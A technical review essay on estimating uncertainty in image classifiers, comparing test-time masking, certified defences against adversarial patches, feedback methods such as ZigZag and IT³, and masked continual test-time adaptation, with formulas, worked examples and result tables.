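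Repeated inference averages predictions over altered copies of a picture, which tends to lower confidence. It would therefore tend to worsen calibration on familiar pictures for a network like ConvNeXt, which is already underconfident on them.

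## The case for averaging predictions over masked copies

Suppose a photograph shows wheels, a ladder, a red cab and a row of lights, and a network labels it "fire engine". If someone covers the lights, the rest should be enough for the network to keep that label. If the label changes to "bus", the network was relying on one small part of the picture.

Advocates of masking generalise from cases like this. A real object usually leaves evidence in many parts of a picture, while a mistake may depend on a local coincidence, such as a texture that resembles part of something else. Right answers should therefore stay the same under masking more often than wrong ones, so a stable prediction would be more likely to be right. The check requires no labels and no second network, but it depends on mistakes relying on more local evidence than right answers do, which is probably true of some mistakes but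 not others.

In *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich argue more broadly that altered copies of an image can stand in for a test set. Someone with a single photograph wants to know how often the network would classify the scene correctly from other camera positions or in different light, and the altered copies replace those missing photographs. Because the correct label is unknown, the average probability of the chosen class replaces accuracy. This second substitution is weaker, because a network can give the same wrong answer for many copies.

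They also recommend changes a camera could plausibly have produced, such as small shifts, and avoid turning pictures upside down. A square of random noise doesn't meet that standard, although it crudely imitates an object blocking part of the view.

Monte Carlo dropout is similar, but it removes units inside the network instead of pixels. *Uncertainty Quantification Based on Block Masking of Test Images* describes masking as dropout "at the input level". A mask removes everything in one part of the picture, whereas an internal unit may combine evidence from all over it. Masking is easier to apply because it needs only the network's inputs and outputs. However, training with dropout prepares a network for missing units, and few networks are trained on images containing squares of noise.

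### The block-masking procedure

The Taipei group's method grew out of an earlier one for estimating a classifier's accuracy on a whole unlabelled dataset. That method multiplied the values inside a block by a constant and counted how often the answer changed. The new version gives a score for each picture:

1. Fill a small square with random colours. The square is 20 by 20 pixels for ordinary photographs and 3 by 3 for the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures.
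2. Place it in the bottom left corner of the picture, then slide it across in steps of 10 pixels (1 pixel for CIFAR-10), making a new masked copy at each position.
3. Run the network on every copy and record the softmax output.
4. Give each copy one vote for its top class. The class with the most votes is the answer.
5. Take the probabilities that the copies gave to this class, and combine their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ into a score.

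The formula for the score is

$$CS = \alpha\,\mu + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

with $\alpha = 1/2$ in all the experiments. The second term is largest when the probability hardly changes from copy to copy. In the earlier example of averaging, three copies gave the winning class probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.63. The standard deviation is 0.31, so the score is 0.72. If all three had given 0.63, the score would have been 0.82.

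This score behaves strangely when the predicted probabilities are low. A network that gave each of 365 classes a probability of 1/365 on every copy would be perfectly steady and score 0.50. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, their standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, so the second term always contributes at least 0.35. Whenever the mean probability is below 0.7, the score is higher than the mean, however much the copies disagree.

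The team acknowledges that the score isn't a probability, so they use it only for ECE and accuracy-versus-confidence curves. For the Brier score, log loss and entropy, they skip the last two steps and use the plain average of the softmax outputs. The results below therefore describe two different kinds of confidence.

A bigger problem is that the mask is too small. A 20 by 20 block covers 0.6% of a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, and the procedure makes about 625 masked copies. The block moves in steps of half its width, so only about four copies hide any given spot. If an answer depends entirely on one such spot, with a probability of 1 when the spot is visible and 0 when it is hidden, the vote is 621 to 4, the mean is 0.994, the standard deviation is 0.08, and the score is 0.97. The procedure would therefore accept an answer that masking is supposed to expose.

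A small sliding block can detect an answer that changes under many different slight disturbances. That happens when a picture is close to the boundary between two classes, and it may well be a useful warning, but a different one from that in the fire engine example. A larger block would come closer to the original idea, though the team reports that mask size had little effect on performance.

### Results on four datasets

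The team tested the method on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, Places365 and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs that the team sorted into 14 broad classes. It had used results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to help design the score, so it added the other two as a fairer test. It also distorted the pictures with blur, noise, fog, contrast changes and other effects. For iNaturalist and Places365, the table gives the median ECE over the distortions at moderate strength.

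| Pictures | Masking | Monte Carlo dropout | Single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0.069 | about 0.01 | about 0.05 |
| ImageNet, clean | 0.026 | about 0.015 | about 0.040 |
| iNaturalist, clean | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.007 |
| Places365, clean | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| iNaturalist, distorted | 0.135 | 0.345 | 0.264 |
| Places365, distorted | 0.173 | 0.290 | 0.201 |

Masking does not consistently lower ECE on clean pictures. Its ECE is lower than a single run's only on ImageNet, and on iNaturalist it is about eight times as high. On distorted pictures, masking has the lowest ECE of the three methods. The team also reports lower ECE than dropout on CIFAR-10 as distortion gets heavier, and a steadier ECE on distorted ImageNet pictures.

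The team read the "about" values off the figures in Ovadia's 2019 comparison instead of running those methods itself, so the values are approximate. The networks behind those figures were different from the ones the team masked. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 was 87.8% with masking and about 90.5% for the published single run, so it's impossible to tell how much of that gap comes from masking and how much from the network. The dropout rate in the borrowed results is also uncertain, since the preprint of *Uncertainty Quantification Based on Block Masking of Test Images* gives it as 0.05 and the published version gives it as 0.1.

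The iNaturalist and Places365 results are better evidence, because the team ran all three methods on those datasets. Compared with a single run, masking cut the median ECE by about half on distorted iNaturalist pictures and by 14% on distorted Places365 pictures. The comparison with dropout is weaker evidence for masking, because dropout did worse than a single run on both distorted sets and may be a weak competitor. Earlier work cited in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation* found dropout about as good as plain softmax confidence at ranking answers on CIFAR and well below it on ImageNet.

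The team then averaged the masking and dropout scores on Places365, which gave the lowest median ECE on distorted pictures (0.151) but the highest on clean ones (0.079). A general drop in confidence would produce this pattern.

It's hard to see how the masking score produces such a drop, though, because the formula tends to raise confidence. On ImageNet, accuracy was 75.9% and ECE was 0.026. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the average score must have been 78.5% or less. If the standard deviation was typically 0.1, the formula gives that result only when the mean probability is about 63%, which would be remarkably low for a network that gets 76% of its answers right. Either masking disturbed the network much more than one would expect from such small blocks, or the ECE values don't come from the formula exactly as printed. The team has published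 its code, so someone could check.

The plain average avoids this puzzle but performs slightly worse than a single run. On clean pictures, its log loss was 0.109 on iNaturalist, compared with 0.104 for a single run, and 1.165 on Places365, compared with 1.108. Its Brier score was also slightly worse on both datasets.

To test novel classes, the team gave the CIFAR-10 network house numbers from SVHN. The most common entropy was 1.066 with masking and about 0.976 with Monte Carlo dropout, out of a maximum of 2.30 for ten classes. This is a small improvement but, like the Places365 figures for noise, it doesn't show that masking better separates these inputs from familiar pictures.

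For the other three datasets, the unfamiliar inputs were images of random coloured pixels. On ImageNet, the entropies with masking largely overlapped with those from a single run. The team considers noise a stringent test because the mask is also noise. But replacing a block of static with more static leaves the image essentially the same, so a network that confidently labels static "lion" will probably do the same for all 625 copies. Such images are also rare in practice.

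### What averaging guarantees

Averaging has one mathematical guarantee, and it applies to any set of copies. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the network gives to the correct class on copy $i$. The function $-\ln p$ is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its curve never passes below the curve. Jensen's inequality then gives

$$-\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(-\ln p_i\right).$$

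The log loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average log loss of the copies. The same holds for the version of the Brier score that sums over all classes.

The guarantee doesn't cover the unmasked picture, so averaging over masked copies can still give a worse prediction than using the unmasked picture alone. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the unmasked picture and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 on three masked copies. The copies' average prediction is 0.5, with a log loss of 0.693. This is slightly lower than their average loss of 0.707, consistent with the inequality, but more than six times the loss of 0.105 on the unmasked picture.

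Averaging over masked copies lowers the log loss on a picture only if the correct class gets a higher average probability across the copies than it got in the unmasked run. This is most likely when the original answer was confidently wrong, because the correct class's probability was already close to zero and could hardly fall further. A few such improvements can outweigh a small decline on many other pictures. Suppose the correct class gets a probability of 0.9 on nine pictures and 0.01 on a tenth, and averaging changes these to 0.8 and 0.1. Nine predictions get worse, but the mean log loss falls from 0.56 to 0.43. Temperature scaling can have a similar effect without extra runs. If there are only two classes, applying $T = 2$ to the original predictions in this example lowers the mean loss to 0.50.

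The same inequality applies to deep ensembles, where it is more useful. Each network in an ensemble sees the original picture and is about as good as any other, so doing better than the average member means doing better than a typical single network. Masked copies contain less information than the original, so their averaged prediction can be better than the average copy's and still be worse than a single run on the unmasked picture. This happened on Places365. The averaged prediction had a log loss of 1.165, so the copies' average loss must have been at least that high, but a single run on the unmasked pictures had a lower loss.

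Averaging carries no such guarantee for accuracy. Suppose there are two classes, and three masked copies assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 to the correct class. Two of the three predictions are right, but the average probability is 0.43, so the averaged prediction is wrong. A majority vote would be right in this case, but in others only the average is right.

### When the parts disagree

A hypothetical classifier with two input features illustrates when masking can reduce overconfidence. Its logit for class A exceeds its logit for class B by $x_1 - 0.5\,x_2$, so the first feature is evidence for A and the second is weaker evidence for B. At (20, 20), the difference is 10 and the confidence in A is 0.99995.

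We can make two masked copies, each with one feature set to zero. Masking $x_2$ makes the difference 20 and gives A a probability of almost exactly 1. Masking $x_1$ makes the difference −10 and gives A a probability of 0.00005. A's average probability over the original and the two copies is 0.667.

The second classifier in the table uses $x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$, so both features are evidence for A. All entries are probabilities of class A.

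| Logit difference | Input | Unmasked | Without $x_2$ | Without $x_1$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - 0.5\,x_2$ | (20, 20) | 0.99995 | 1.000 | 0.00005 | 0.667 |
| $x_1 - 0.5\,x_2$ | (2, 2) | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.627 |
| $x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$ | (20, 20) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.99995 | 0.99998 |

Masking does not help the second classifier, because it gives the same answer for every copy. Masking can reduce overconfidence only where parts of the input support different classes. The same limit applies to a ReLU network on inputs far out along a ray.

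Even for the first classifier, the benefit is limited. If the training data lie around (2, 2), the point (20, 20) is far outside them, and masking removes nearly all of its excess confidence. But its averaged confidence is still 0.667, compared with 0.627 at (2, 2). A user who rejects the least confident answers would therefore still reject (2, 2) first, as they would without masking.

The value 0.667 also has little to do with the chance of being right. It reflects that two of the three versions favour A. Leaving the unmasked input out of the average would change it to 0.5, and the method doesn't determine which value is better.

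### Votes that an attacker cannot overturn

The best case for masking comes from computer security. An adversarial patch is a small region of a picture that an attacker may change in any way, like a sticker on a stop sign. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a classifier whose answer provably can't change under such an attack if enough masked copies agree.

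The method hides most of the picture. In a CIFAR-10 picture, which is 32 pixels wide, it keeps a window of four columns and replaces the rest with a special value that means "no data". The network trains on pictures masked this way, so it learns to classify from a narrow strip. At test time, the window takes each of the 32 possible positions, wrapping around at the edge. For each position, the network votes for every class whose logit is above a threshold, or abstains if there is none. The class with the most votes wins.

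Suppose the attacker changes a square five pixels wide, in columns 10 to 14. The first window to touch the patch starts at column 7 and the last starts at column 14, so eight windows touch it. The other 24 contain only original pixels, so the network's votes on them don't change. In general, a patch $m$ columns wide touches $m + s - 1$ windows of width $s$.

At worst, the attacker takes eight votes from the leading class and gives eight to its closest rival, which changes the gap by 16. The answer $c$ is therefore safe if its vote count $n_c$ satisfies

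$$n_c > \max_{c' \neq c} n_{c'} + 2(m + s - 1).$$

A vote of 25 for "dog" and 7 for "cat" can become 17 to 15 at worst, so "dog" still wins. A vote of 22 to 10 could become 14 to 18, so the prediction gets no certificate. The proof covers every possible patch of that size, including patches produced by future attacks.

With 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi classified 83.8% of clean pictures correctly and could certify 57.6% of all pictures as both correct and safe. An earlier certified defence reached 47.8% and 30.3%. A narrow strip of a complex photograph is often not enough to identify the object, and on ImageNet, with patches of 42 by 42 pixels, Levine and Feizi's figures were only 44.6% and 13.9%.

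Vision transformers made the method much more practical. These networks divide a picture into small squares and turn each into a token, a list of numbers that also records the square's position. In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) left out the tokens for fully masked squares, so most of the hidden area needs no fill. Their ImageNet results for patches covering 2% of the picture are as follows.

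| Network and window width | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with voting | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 19 pixels | 76.1% | 51.5% | 18.3% |
| Small transformer, 19 pixels | 79.9% | 63.5% | 31.6% |
| Larger transformer, 19 pixels | 81.8% | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| Larger transformer, 37 pixels | 81.8% | 73.2% | 38.2% |

The loss of accuracy on clean pictures shrank from about 25 percentage points to 9. Leaving out tokens also saves time. Salman and colleagues combined this with moving the window ten pixels at a time, and the larger transformer then processed 1,024 pictures in 3.2 seconds with voting. It took 0.95 seconds without voting, while the ResNet-50 took 149.5 seconds with voting. Many correct answers still lack certificates. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that PatchGuard, another defence of this type, could certify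 only 47.6% of the ImageNet pictures it classified correctly.

The proof works because most copies hide the patch. With a small sliding block, most copies leave the patch in view, so the attacker would usually win a majority vote. Defences that use small masks therefore closely examine the copies that disagree with the majority. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) places masks so that exactly $k$ of them fully hide any patch of a known size. If the copies disagree and some class appears exactly $k$ times, the method returns that class, even though it is in the minority. Most of each picture stays visible, and accuracy on clean pictures stays close to that of an ordinary network. Against an attacker, at least, this is a better use of small masks than averaging, which would let the hundreds of copies that show the patch outweigh the few that hide it.

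None of these proofs extends to shifted inputs in general. A patch leaves most of the windows unchanged, but fog, blur or an unusual camera angle changes all of them. If all 32 windows in the CIFAR-10 example may change, the proof requires a lead of more than 64 votes, but the largest possible lead is 32. Levine and Feizi tested their method against an attack that makes small changes to every pixel, which their guarantee does not cover. The method's accuracy fell somewhat below that of an undefended network.

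*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that can certify answers for pictures that may already contain a patch, which earlier methods with small masks couldn't do. But its theory explicitly assumes that every input is either a clean picture or a patched copy of one, and that the network classifies the clean picture correctly. The theory therefore doesn't cover a photograph taken in fog, which has no clean version hidden under a patch.

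A certificate also guarantees only that the answer won't change, not that it is correct. If the network trained on white cats and grey dogs gets a picture of a white bear that fills the frame, every window contains white fur, so the vote could be 32 to 0 for "cat". The wrong answer would then be certified, because it has the largest possible lead.

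## The case for feeding the answer back into the network

Masking cannot expose the white-bear mistake, but feedback inference might, because it gives the network the whole picture again along with its first answer. If "cat" is right, supplying it should change the output little, but if it is wrong, the mismatch between the picture and the label may change the second output.

An ordinary classifier has no input for an answer, so feedback inference requires adding such an input and training the network to use it.

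### A slot for the answer

Durasov, Dorndorf and colleagues (2022), in *ZigZag*, add the input by changing only the network's first layer. A colour picture has three channels, for red, green and blue, and the answer can go into a fourth. Call the network $f(x, s)$, where $x$ is the picture and $s$ is the content of this slot. Training uses every example in two ways: once with zeros in the slot, meaning "no answer supplied", and once with the correct answer $y$. The loss is the sum of the two:

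$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x, 0),\, y\big) + \mathcal{L}\big(f(x, y),\, y\big)$$

The network thus learns to output $y$ in both cases. At test time nobody knows $y$, so the network's first output takes its place:

$$y_0 = f(x, 0), \qquad y_1 = f(x, y_0), \qquad u = \lVert y_0 - y_1 \rVert$$

The prediction is still $y_0$. The distance $u$ serves only as a measure of uncertainty.

Suppose a network with the classes cat, dog and bear gives the same first output for two pictures:

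| Picture | First output $y_0$ | Second output $y_1$ | Distance $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | (0.93, 0.05, 0.02) | 0.04 |
| A dog | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) | 0.64 |

Softmax confidence is 90% for both pictures, so only the distance separates the right answer from the wrong one. The method still labels the second picture "cat", even though the second output slightly favours "dog". A user could send every picture with a distance above, say, 0.3 to a human.

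The argument for this pattern is that training pairs each picture only with zeros or with its correct answer, so a wrong $y_0$ creates a combination that never occurred in training. Networks tend to behave unpredictably on such inputs, so $y_1$ is unlikely to be close to $y_0$. The same should happen with a picture from a novel class, because every possible $y_0$ is wrong.

### Why the two outputs might agree anyway

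The training loss doesn't guarantee any of this. A network could output whatever is in the slot unless the slot holds zeros. During training the slot holds only zeros or the correct answer, so copying brings the second loss term down to zero. At test time, $y_1$ would then equal $y_0$ for every picture, whether or not $y_0$ was correct. A network that ignored the slot would also give two identical answers. The method works only if the slot influences the output without overriding the picture, and the loss doesn't favor networks that do this.

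A classifier would probably copy imperfectly, because the correct answers in training consist of zeros and ones, while $y_0$ contains fractions. This makes the problem harder to spot. For example, a second output for two classes might depend only on the slot, with logits equal to ten times the slot's values. A $y_0$ of (0.6, 0.4) then gives logits of 6 and 4, so $y_1$ is (0.88, 0.12) and the distance is 0.40. At a first confidence of 90% the distance is 0.14, and at 99% it is 0.01. The distance is only the softmax confidence in another form, although it looks like a sensible uncertainty score. It also fails at 50%, where a distance of zero would indicate certainty although the classifier is completely undecided.

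Durasov, Dorndorf and colleagues also trained a network to estimate age, a single number, from a face, and the results are evidence against perfect copying. If the network copied perfectly, the distance would be zero for every picture and the AUROC would be 0.5. Instead, the distance separated photographs of faces from cartoon faces with an AUROC of 0.773, slightly above a deep ensemble's 0.755.

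Even a network that does compare the picture with the label can miss a mistake. Suppose a photograph of a husky produces nearly the same internal features as photographs of wolves. The husky paired with "wolf" then closely resembles the pictures given that label in training, so the second output will probably confirm the error. The pair is unfamiliar only if the network's features distinguish huskies from wolves, and in that case the first pass had a fair chance of being right. Pearce and colleagues attributed more of softmax's failures to overlapping features than to softmax itself, so this problem could affect many of the mistakes that matter.

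### How ZigZag compares with ensembles

Durasov and colleagues compared ZigZag with an ordinary single run, Monte Carlo dropout with five runs, and a deep ensemble of five networks. They trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For inputs from novel classes, they used clothing pictures, house numbers and ImageNet-O.

The table also includes a score for how well uncertainty ranks the errors. It is computed by sorting the answers by uncertainty and measuring how much more accurate the most certain ones are than answers picked at random. A random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The paper calls this a measure of calibration, but the score depends only on the order of the answers, so a method can score well even if its confidence is badly calibrated.

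| Measure | Single run | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | ZigZag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 89.0% | 90.9% | 92.9% | 92.8% |
| Error ranking, digits | 0.712 | 0.932 | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Error ranking, CIFAR-10 | 0.884 | 0.889 | 0.911 | 0.897 |
| Error ranking, ImageNet | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| AUROC, digits and clothes | 0.773 | 0.953 | 0.984 | 0.982 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 0.825 | 0.854 | 0.915 | 0.901 |
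| AUROC, ImageNet and ImageNet-O | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Time to run | 1× | 5× | 5× | 2× |
| Time to train | 1× | 1–1.3× | 5× | 1–1.3× |

ZigZag comes close to the ensemble with much less computation. An ImageNet ensemble of only two networks scored 0.81 for error ranking and 0.53 for AUROC, just below ZigZag's 0.82 and 0.54. No method worked on ImageNet-O, though the classifier was a ResNet-50, the same design that Hendrycks and colleagues used to select that dataset's images.

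For photographs, the improvement over a single run is small when the task is to rank right answers above wrong ones, and larger when it is to detect house numbers. The biggest improvements are on digits, but the single network there looks like an unusually weak baseline. It reached an AUROC of only 0.773 at telling digits from clothes, while a similar network reached 0.929 on a test the team meant to be harder, with the digits 0 to 4 as the known classes and 5 to 9 as novel. On that test ZigZag reached 0.994 and the ensemble 0.979, so both still beat the single network, but by a much smaller margin.

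ZigZag's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also puzzling. Its prediction comes from one ordinary pass with zeros in the slot, yet it is right 3.8 percentage points more often than the single network. The two-part training apparently produced a better classifier, and better classifiers often have more informative confidence too. Comparing the distance $u$ with the entropy of $y_0$ in the same network would isolate the contribution of the second pass, but the published comparison uses the entropy of a separately trained network. The distance correlates strongly (above 0.9) with the actual loss on held-out digits and CIFAR pictures, but this doesn't settle how much the second pass contributes, since an imperfect copier's distance would also tend to be larger on uncertain answers.

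### Watching a sequence settle

Some networks already use feedback to improve their answers. To trace roads in an aerial photograph, such a network draws a rough map, receives that map as an extra input, and draws a better one. Two pieces of road with a gap between them hint that trees may be hiding the stretch in the middle. Starting from a blank map $y_0 = 0$, the outputs are

$$y_i = f(x, y_{i-1}), \qquad i = 1, \dots, N.$$

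*Enabling Uncertainty Estimation in Iterative Neural Networks* (Durasov, Oner and colleagues, 2024) uses the variance of these outputs to measure uncertainty. The road network estimates each pixel's distance to the nearest road. Successive estimates of 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 for one pixel have a variance below 0.01, while estimates of 8, 3 and 1 have a variance of 8.7. Both sequences end at 1, but the second took longer to get there. Averaging the variance over all pixels gives one score for the picture.

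Unlike in ZigZag's training, the slot receives the network's own imperfect output after each step, and the loss compares every $y_i$ with the correct map. A network that copied its previous output would repeat its errors, which the loss penalizes, so training discourages copying wherever the early outputs are wrong.

The theoretical case treats each step as a move towards more probable answers:

$$y_{i+1} - y_i \;\propto\; \frac{\partial \log p(y_i \mid x)}{\partial y_i}$$

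For a clear, familiar picture, the probability $p$ has a sharp peak at the right answer, and the sequence reaches it quickly. Noisy training data flatten the peak, so the sequence takes longer. For an unfamiliar input, there may be no clear peak at all. This relation comes from work on denoising autoencoders, networks that learn to restore corrupted inputs, and applying it to road maps is an analogy. Taken literally, the relation poses a problem because a flat $p$ implies small steps and therefore low variance. The case for unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on the observation that outputs become erratic for them. In a small experiment with one input number, successive outputs nearly coincided inside the training range and oscillated outside it. For aircraft wings and cars, the outputs for unfamiliar shapes needed significantly more steps to settle.

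The main tests used RoadTracer, which has satellite pictures of forty cities, and a more rural dataset from Massachusetts. The team also tested convolutional and fully connected networks on digits.

| Measure | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | Successive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error ranking, city roads | 0.302 | 0.722 | 0.692 |
| Error ranking, Massachusetts roads | 0.196 | 0.787 | 0.793 |
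| AUROC, city and Massachusetts roads | 0.613 | 0.670 | 0.671 |
| AUROC, ordinary and unusual cars | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| AUROC, digits and clothes, convolutional | 0.944 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| AUROC, digits and clothes, fully connected | 0.615 | 0.895 | 0.896 |
| Time to run | 5× | 5× | 2.7–3× |
| Time to train | 1× | 5× | 2–3× |

Again the feedback method roughly matches the ensemble with less computation. It also produces more accurate maps. On the city pictures, its overlap with the true roads was 68.6%, against 60.8% for the ensemble and 54.3% for a single run without feedback. On digits the effect on accuracy was small and mixed. Feedback scored 99.0% against the ensemble's 98.8% with the convolutional network, and 97.4% against 97.7% with the fully connected one. This difference between tasks makes sense, because a half-finished map contains many more clues about the rest of the answer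 than a single class label does. The good results on roads may not carry over to classifiers of photographs.

The final answer can be right even when the variance is high. In one of Durasov and colleagues' examples, the network eventually finds a road under trees, and the variance there is high because the first maps missed it. A sequence can also settle quickly on a mistake, so low variance doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

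### Changing the network instead of measuring it

ZigZag and the variance of successive outputs indicate how far a user can trust an answer, but they don't change the network's weights or correct its answers. Other methods, which are forms of test-time adaptation, use repeated passes as a training signal to adjust the weights on the test input itself, and then give a new answer. They can fix mistakes that a measure of uncertainty could only flag, but they can also make right answers wrong.

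*IT³* (Durasov, Shocher and colleagues, 2025) starts from a network with ZigZag's slot and training. When a test picture arrives, the method adjusts the weights to shrink the distance between $y_0$ and $y_1$, usually in one to three steps. After each picture or batch, it restores the original weights. The name refers to idempotence, the property that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once, as with rounding a number.

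There are two bad ways to shrink the distance. The adjustment could drag $y_1$ towards a wrong $y_0$, or it could teach the network to copy its slot. The team recognised both dangers and therefore computes the second output with a frozen copy of the original network, $F$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IT}^3} = \lVert F(x, f_\theta(x, 0)) - f_\theta(x, 0) \rVert$$

Only the weights $\theta$ change, so the first output has to move towards the second. This stops the network from learning to copy at test time. This doesn't help if the network already learned to copy during its original training, because the distance would be near zero from the start.

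Moving $y_0$ towards $y_1$ improves the answer only if $y_1$ is closer to the truth. But according to the argument for ZigZag, a wrong $y_0$ makes $y_1$ unpredictable, which helps detect the error but makes $y_1$ a poor target for correcting it. The IT³ paper argues instead that the trained network moves an unfamiliar combination of picture and answer back towards combinations like those in training. Perhaps this happens when $y_0$ is only slightly wrong, and $y_1$ becomes unpredictable when $y_0$ is badly wrong.

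The adjustment helped, but by widely varying amounts. For a network trained on city roads and tested on Massachusetts, overlap with the true roads rose from 39.5% to 46.4% with batches of four pictures and to 48.7% with batches of sixteen. Average error in predicting unusual cars' drag fell by 11% when the network adapted to one car at a time, and by 18% with batches of four. For unusual wings, error fell by about 2%. On pictures deliberately corrupted with noise, blur, fog and similar effects (the CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C test sets), IT³ made fewer errors than the other adaptation methods in the comparison. Durasov and colleagues acknowledge that IT³ can be hard to apply to a single input that contains little information.

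A version that keeps its adjusted weights did much better, with an overlap of 69.8% on roads. But the team presented the pictures in order of difficulty, which it determined from the original network's error on each one. Calculating that error requires the correct maps, so a user without them could not order the pictures this way.

The paper also reports a correlation of −0.94 between accuracy and the distance on ImageNet-C. Each data point is a batch, and the batches range from lightly to heavily corrupted. Any score that rises with corruption would correlate with accuracy in this way, so the correlation doesn't show that the distance can pick out the wrong answers within a batch.

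### Training the copies to agree

*MEMO* (2021) works with an ordinary classifier and needs no slot. It runs test-time augmentation on the test picture, then adjusts all of the network's weights to reduce the entropy of the averaged output. This entropy is zero only if the network gives the same class a probability of 1 on every copy. In the earlier averaging example, the network favoured the first class on two of the three copies, and the average was (0.63, 0.28, 0.08), which has an entropy of 0.85. If an adjustment made the network output (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for all three copies, the entropy would fall to 0.39 and the confidence would rise from 63% to 90%.

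Plain averaging would have kept the 63% as a sign that the copies disagree. *MEMO* removes that disagreement by training, which is useful if the majority was right and the third copy was misleading. But the entropy would fall by exactly the same amount if all three copies moved to (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), so minimizing it raises confidence whether the copies agree on the right class or a wrong one.

Reconstructing masked patches avoids this weakness. The network hides part of the test image, fills it in from the rest, and adjusts its weights to bring the result closer to the hidden pixels. Those pixels are known, so the adjustment has a correct target even though the class is unknown. But better reconstruction improves classification only to the extent that the two tasks rely on the same features. A network can restore a white bear's fur perfectly and still classify the bear as a cat. As Durasov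 and colleagues point out, a task such as filling in patches also suits images in particular, and finding an equivalent for other data isn't straightforward.

The methods differ in what someone with an existing classifier would have to do:

| Method | Special training beforehand | Weights at test time | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZigZag | Yes, with an answer slot | Fixed | Stays at $y_0$ |
| Variance of successive outputs | Yes, unless the network already refines its output | Fixed | Stays at the last output |
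| IT³ | Yes, with an answer slot | Change | Can change |
| MEMO | No | Change | Can change |
| Reconstructing masked patches | Yes, with a reconstruction task | Change | Can change |

Adapting also takes more time and memory. In three tests, IT³ took four to six times as long as a single run. For batches of 128 ImageNet-C images, it needed 7.4 GB of memory, compared with 4.5 GB without adaptation and 13.5 GB for MEMO.

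### Masks in a network that keeps adapting

Restoring the weights after each batch limits the damage from a bad adjustment to that batch. Continual test-time adaptation instead carries the adjusted weights forward so that a network can follow gradual changes such as worsening weather, but errors can then build on each other.

The simplest form of this is pseudo-labelling, which trains the network on its own answers as if they were correct. In *Family Matters*, Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report its results on the fifteen corruptions of ImageNet-C, applied one after another at the highest severity. The error rate rose from 45.7% on the ninth corruption to 93.8% on the tenth, and stayed above 98% for the rest. On the eleventh, a change in brightness, the same network had an error rate of only 26.4% without adaptation.

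The team's own method compares the network's outputs on the whole picture and on two copies with 10% and 20% of the content masked. One term of the loss pulls the outputs for more heavily masked versions towards those for less masked ones. A second term reduces the entropy of each output. The method works on an ordinary trained network and updates it once per batch, changing less than 0.1% of the weights. These updates change how the network responds to later pictures, whereas averaging over masked copies leaves the weights fixed.

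The study's main question is what to mask. A spatial mask blacks out a square or scattered pixels. A frequency mask treats the picture as a sum of waves and removes some of them, which alters every pixel. Long waves carry broad shapes and shading, and short ones carry edges and texture. These are the average error rates for a vision transformer:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C, tenth pass |
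|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 28.2% | 35.4% | 55.8% | 56.2% |
| One masked square | 8.9% | 19.8% | 37.4% | 33.3% |
| Long waves masked | 12.3% | 30.7% | 43.4% | 91.7% |
| REM, which picks patches by the network's attention | 9.4% | 23.4% | 39.2% | 36.9% |

Masking a square gave the lowest average error on all three sets and kept improving over ten passes through ImageNet-C. Masking long waves gave reasonable results on the first pass, so a short test would have missed its later collapse. By the fourth pass, its error averaged 60.9% with a standard deviation of 33.8 points over three runs, so some runs had failed while others were still fine.

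Doloriel and colleagues suggest that a mask is harmful when it removes information that the corruption left intact. Blur already destroys fine detail, so removing the low frequencies as well leaves the network with little to learn from. A black square leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Their explanation is qualitative, and they note that masks of equal size don't necessarily remove equal amounts of information.

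Masking scattered pixels also worked poorly. The team adapted the transformer to ten ImageNet-C corruptions and then tested it on the other five without further changes. Its error was 49.4% with no adaptation, 41.3% with square masks, 99.3% with scattered pixels and 95.1% with short waves masked. But in the same test on CIFAR-10-C, square masks raised the error on pixelated pictures from 24.7% to 31.0%.

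The best mask also depends on the network. On a ResNet-50, masking long waves gave 62.2% error on ImageNet-C and masking a square gave 64.9%, while ROID, an adaptation method without masks, gave 54.4%. On a ConvNeXt, square masks cut the error from 48.3% to 34.2%, but masking long waves raised it to 87.6%. The gains can be small outside the standard test sets. For a transformer classifying the feeding activity of farmed fish, square masks lowered the average error from 37.0% to 34.1%, but REM raised it to 42.7%.

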